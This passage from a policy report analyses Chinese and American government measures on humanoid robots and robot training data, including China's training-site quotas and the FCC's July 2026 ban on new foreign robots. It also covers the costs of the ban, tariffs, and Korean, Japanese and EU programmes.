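MERICS sums up China's position in embodied AI as strong hardware and weak software. Half a dozen executives and researchers similarly told Reuters that humanoids lack the intelligence for general-purpose work. Jia Baoxiong, a scientist at the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, said the difficulty is now in the last centimetre, or even millimetre, of a movement.

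Researchers outside China keep choosing Chinese robots for their tests, which supports the earlier verdict on hardware. RoboColosseum uses a Unitree G1 as its humanoid, and so does the simulated test of general models on household and industrial tasks in Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026).

It is now too harsh to call China's robot models weak. They lead the American ones in RoboDojo's simulator and came close to them or beat them in some tests on physical robots. China's general models still seem weak, though there is little evidence. On physical robots, the American model π0.5 is still the best robot model that anyone can download, more than a year after its release. Chinese developers can use it too, so the American lead in published models holds them back less than the ranking suggests.

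## What governments have done about robots and robot data

China's government funds sites for recording robot data, on the assumption that this data will decide who leads in embodied AI. The American government keeps out new foreign robots. Its measures are based only on the assumption that relying on foreign machines is dangerous, so they could achieve their aim and still slow American robot research. South Korea and Japan fund shared robot models, and European Union law gives robot buyers a right to much of the data their robots generate.

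### China's plans and subsidies

The Chinese Communist Party's proposals for the 2026–2030 five-year plan, adopted in October 2025, list embodied AI among six industries of the future, alongside quantum technology, biomanufacturing, hydrogen and fusion energy, brain-computer interfaces and 6G. Provincial and city officials learn from the list which industries Beijing wants to develop, and they compete to attract companies in those industries, though the list doesn't set a budget. The plan depends on all five premises because it treats strength in robots as a route to lasting strength in AI.

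A more specific order, issued in June 2026, requires ten provinces to name at least 20 training sites each, or 200 in total, compared with the 64 data collection centres that were open in July. The order depends on the premises that robots give China more usable data and that no other kind of data works as well. At the Cixi centre's claimed rate, 200 sites of its size would take about 17 years to record the 100 million hours that some developers want, or about 300 years at AgiBot's output per robot.

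Whether the order works depends mostly on which sites the provinces name. Working factories, shops and hospitals would add the variety of scenes that helped most in the AgiBot World experiment. Another 200 mock kitchens would add much less, but officials with a quota of sites to meet have little reason to prefer a factory where access is hard to negotiate.

China also offers vouchers that companies can spend on data, which avoids part of this problem. Unlike a subsidy for robots, a voucher gives a centre money only when a developer chooses its recordings. Vouchers would still not make the least productive centres viable, because their recordings cost several times their selling price to make. The vouchers could also fail if developers spend them on whatever data is cheapest, or if a city accepts them only at its own centre.

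In November 2025, China's planning agency warned that the country had too many humanoid makers, a warning that conflicts with the subsidies. Consolidation would help China keep a lead, because data from fewer makers would be easier to combine. But the agency doesn't run the local governments that fund the weaker companies. A city that has paid for a robot maker's factory will probably keep buying its robots, and the warning will have little effect until those purchases stop.

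China could also restrict exports of robot AI. On 16 October 2026 it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Nothing in those three categories refers to robots or their recordings, but the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas, which could include robot models. Selling a humanoid abroad with a restricted model on board seems closer to deployment than to offering access through an app, which the draft exempts. Whether any robot model is advanced enough to be restricted will depend on the final list.

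The draft controls exempt technology that is already public, so they would do little to stop the leak that matters most now, which is foreign laboratories training on public datasets such as AgiBot World. If the controls made Chinese companies reluctant to publish new datasets, foreign developers would lose a useful source of training data, and Chinese companies would give up the influence they gain by setting formats that other developers use.

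China has more leverage through its supply of magnets. In April 2025 it began requiring export licences for some rare-earth magnets. This measure depends only on China's lead in hardware, so it works regardless of which training data turns out to matter.

### The American ban on new foreign robots

Most electronic devices need authorisation from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) before they can be imported or sold in the United States. On 28 July 2026 the FCC (2026) added "advanced robotic devices" from every foreign country to its Covered List of products it can no longer authorise. It had to add them because the law requires it to list whatever the government's national security agencies find to be an unacceptable risk. The law firm Morrison Foerster writes in *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* that the target is widely understood to be China.

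The definition covers mobile ground robots that weigh more than 4.4 pounds (2 kilograms), sense their surroundings, connect to a network and use software to move or collect data. This includes humanoids and robot dogs. The table shows how the rules apply to the main cases.

| Case | What the rules allow |
|---|---|
| New foreign-made humanoid or robot dog | No import or sale without an exemption |
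| Model authorised before 28 July 2026 | Import and sale continue |
| Software fixes for an authorised model | Allowed until at least January 2029 |
| New motors or other hardware in an authorised model | Only with a waiver |
| Robots that customers already own | No restriction |
| Purchases by federal agencies | Not affected |
| Fixed industrial arms | Not covered |
| Driverless vehicles in warehouses | May be covered, even on preset paths |
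| Unauthorised robots for research | Limited imports allowed |

The row on warehouse vehicles is based on guidance the FCC issued in August. Crowell & Moring's *FCC Clarifies Covered List for Power Inverters and Advanced Robotic Devices* (2026) describes that guidance. The ban exempts fixed arms, so it doesn't affect most of the American market for industrial robots.

The security agencies gave two reasons for the ban. Relying on foreign robots could leave the United States short of supplies, and a networked robot could be used to spy on Americans or be taken over remotely. Neither reason concerns training data. The first assumes that another country leads in making robots, which is true of China. The second is about who receives a robot's recordings, and the ban is poorly suited to that problem. According to the FCC fact sheet, people can keep using robots they own and shops can keep selling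 authorised models, so any spying those machines make possible would continue. The FCC also allows software updates, including security patches, to models it has already authorised. Stopping the patches would make the robots easier to attack, but a dishonest maker could also use an update to change what a robot sends back.

A rule about data would address the spying risk more directly. Since April 2025, the Justice Department has restricted transfers of Americans' bulk biometric data to China. That rule could cover footage of faces regardless of who built the camera.

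A robot counts as foreign unless it meets the standard for a "domestic end product". It must be made in the United States, and American parts must account for more than 65% of the total cost of its parts, rising to 75% in 2029. A robot designed in California and assembled in Shenzhen would count as foreign. So would one assembled in Texas with imported actuators, if those make up 40 to 60% of the cost of its parts, as McKinsey estimates. The parts requirement doesn't apply to commercial off-the-shelf products, broadly those already on sale to the public in large quantities. An American maker could use that exception once its robot sells well, but a start-up with a new design could not. The ban is therefore hardest on young companies, although it might be expected to protect them.

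Foreign makers can ask the Department of War for an exemption until 1 January 2028. They must list every component and submit a plan, with committed spending, to manufacture in the United States. Morrison Foerster thinks an application is very unlikely to succeed if the robot depends heavily on Chinese parts. Since China makes most of the world's rare-earth magnets, South Korean, Japanese and European makers could also struggle to get an exemption, unless the department is lenient about magnets.

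The rules may loosen. The FCC narrowed its ban on foreign drones within two weeks and its ban on power inverters within a month. In October it granted the first waiver for hardware changes to an authorised robot, the law firm Wiley reported in *Covered List Roundup*. This is probably the waiver for Intel's foreign-made factory robots that TechRadar covered in *The FCC has started to ban gadgets with 'foreign surveillance chips' inside*.

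### What the ban costs each side

For now, American researchers can still import robots covered by the ban. FCC rules let organisations import up to 4,000 unauthorised devices for research and development, according to Wiley's *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Power Inverters and Advanced Robotic Devices* (2026). The FCC has proposed cutting that limit to 40 for equipment on the Covered List. Forty robots are enough for most university laboratories, and the Cixi centre has no more than that. But Nvidia, Apple and Meta have each bought hundreds of Unitree's robots, and AgiBot's fleet experiment used 96 robots at once. The lower limit would prevent American researchers from repeating that experiment with new Chinese humanoids.

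Laboratories can also keep buying authorised models, but those will become outdated. Unitree improved the G1's motors and cooling between its early versions and June 2026, and a robot with changes like these now needs a waiver before it can be sold to an American customer. Tests on robot arms should continue as before, because fixed arms aren't covered. Three of the four robots in RoboColosseum are arms.

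The effect on the cost of data is modest, because an American trainer's wages come to about four times the yearly cost of a Chinese humanoid. If an American company had to pay twice as much for a robot, each hour of recording would cost about 20% more, and at three times the price it would cost about 40% more. A company that records in India or Vietnam can avoid both American wages and the ban, because the FCC controls only what enters the American market. An American developer could pay a contractor in Hanoi to steer the newest Unitree robots and send back the recordings.

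People wearing head cameras or carrying grippers produce most of the data that American companies hold. The ban doesn't apply to those devices, which can't move around by themselves.

Chinese companies worry about the models they have yet to release. Chen (2026), in *FCC robot restrictions cast uncertainty over Unitree and China's consumer robotics exports*, reported that the companies were still working out the effects a week after the announcement. Unitree has the most to lose among the big makers, with 13.3% of its 2025 revenue coming from the United States. Losing all those sales would cost it about a quarter of the revenue growth it reported for the first nine months of 2026, and sales of models already authorised delay the loss. The ban also takes little training data away from Chinese developers, because the makers seem to receive little data from their customers by default.

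Its clearest benefit is to give investors a reason to fund American humanoid makers, which would no longer have to match the price of each new Chinese model at home. That will help only if the makers can also get parts. If customers in the protected market pay twice as much for a robot, the market may stay small, giving suppliers little reason to build the magnet and gear factories the United States lacks.

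### Tariffs and an American strategy

Industrial arms, which the FCC left out, could still face tariffs. The Commerce Department began investigating imports of robots and industrial machinery in September 2025 and found that they threaten national security. President Trump accepted the finding on 28 October 2026 but ordered trade talks instead of tariffs, according to *Robot imports ‘threaten to impair the national security’, Trump says* (Stan, 2026). Officials have to report back within 180 days, by late April 2027. The government could still impose tariffs, quotas or fees, or set up a programme to encourage investment in American factories.

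Tariffs would rest on the same premise as the ban, that other countries lead in making robots. They could also leave the United States with fewer robots at work, and therefore less usable data. A 25% tariff would add about $7,750 to the price of an average arm, so an arm that would have paid for itself in two years would take two and a half. Trump's proclamation names no country, and much of the cost could fall on buyers of Japanese and European robots.

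The investigation also covers computer-controlled machining centres, grinding equipment and presses, 凤凰网 reported. An American company would need these machines to make gears or screws for robots, so a tariff on them would make it more expensive to replace Chinese parts. Bob Little, a former head of robotics strategy at the parts maker Novanta, considers the shortage of American-made sensors, actuators and precision gears the area that most needs help, according to 蕃新聞 (2026). Fanuc, Yaskawa and Teradyne have announced plans to expand production in the United States, but this would increase American output of robots sooner than output of parts.

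American robot companies have asked for government support. In March 2025 the automation association A3 proposed a national robotics strategy with a federal robotics office and tax incentives for companies that buy robots. Tax incentives would put more robots to work, which could produce more data if the buyers record it. Neither the ban nor the October proclamation funds robot purchases or data recording. In December 2025 Politico reported that the administration was considering an executive order on robotics.

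### South Korea, Japan and the European Union

South Korea's industry ministry launched the K-Humanoid Alliance in April 2025 with about 40 companies and universities, which plan to build a common robot model by 2028. The alliance assumes that a country can make up for having few humanoid makers by pooling what its companies know. South Korea has advanced chip, car and battery plants where robots could record unusual and valuable work. The plan will fail if competing companies contribute only the recordings they don't need.

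Japan is trying something similar through the AI Robot Association, a non-profit led by Tetsuya Ogata of Waseda University. It has about 20 billion yen ($130 million) of public money to collect data and build an open robot model. One of its first datasets, *AIRoA MoMa* (2025), contains about 94 hours of recordings from a mobile household robot, 3% as much as AgiBot World. The project is based on the idea that more robot data makes better AI, but it has very little data so far. Japan has a large advantage in its arm makers and their customers, which will help only if they start saving camera images along with joint positions.

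The European Union's most relevant measure is the Data Act, a general data law that has applied since September 2025. Under the act, the user of a connected product can obtain the data it generates and pass it to another company, and the maker needs a contract with the user before it can use non-personal data. A German factory that buys a Chinese robot therefore has a legal claim to the data the robot generates, which weakens the premise that making robots gives a country more usable data.

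The law bars users from using the data to develop a competing product, and it's unclear how much camera footage it covers, because it excludes recorded content. Joint readings from a factory's robots would be of little use without the matching images. In October 2025 the EU also announced about €1 billion for AI in ten sectors, including robotics. If the money were split equally, robotics would get about €100 million, less than half of what Chinese state bodies spent on humanoids and related items in six months of 2026.

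### If robot recordings prove decisive

In this case, progress would depend on how many robots are recording and how varied their work is. Even if every humanoid shipped in 2026 did nothing but record at Cixi's claimed rate, reaching 100 million hours would take two to three years. Robot AI would improve more slowly than AI for text or software, and governments could see who was ahead by counting robots and usable hours.

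China's order for training sites would be a sensible investment if the sites were varied, and its cheap robots would give it a lasting advantage. China would also have a reason to stop publishing datasets and to attach conditions to robot exports, such as requiring buyers to share their recordings. Export controls on AI would then probably extend to robot data.

The ban would start to hurt the United States. American developers would need thousands of robots at work before American factories could supply them, and a limit of 40 research imports would slow them just as they needed to catch up. They could record abroad, or the government could keep the ban for sensitive sites and allow imports elsewhere, with rules on where the recordings go. Pooling data with South Korea, Japan and Europe would help more than any tariff, since those places have many of the factories where useful work takes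 place.

### If human video or simulation is enough

If people wearing cameras could record most of the training data, companies could collect it wherever enough people agreed to take part, and the country that makes the robots would have no special advantage in collecting it. Many of China's training centres would have recorded data that nobody needed, apart from the few hours used to fit a model to a particular robot. Forty imported robots would be enough to record those hours, so the ban would do little harm to American research.

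If robot AI can be trained mainly on video and simulations, computing power would matter more. Both methods need advanced chips, which the United States already restricts, so controls on those chips would affect competition in robot AI more than any rule about robots. Progress could also be as fast as in other kinds of AI, leaving governments less time to prepare for the effects on factory and warehouse jobs.

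Governments would also have to consider the people in the videos. Low-paid workers in China record their skills to train robots that may later replace them, and households in India and Vietnam send footage of their homes to companies abroad. Their governments could demand better pay or a share of the value, or restrict exports of the recordings, as some countries do with raw minerals.

American companies might then have the best robot models but too few robots to run them on. Chinese makers would lack access to those models only if American developers stopped publishing them or letting foreign customers use them. Under the present ban, a factory in Vietnam could buy the newest Chinese humanoid to run an American model, but a factory in Ohio couldn't.
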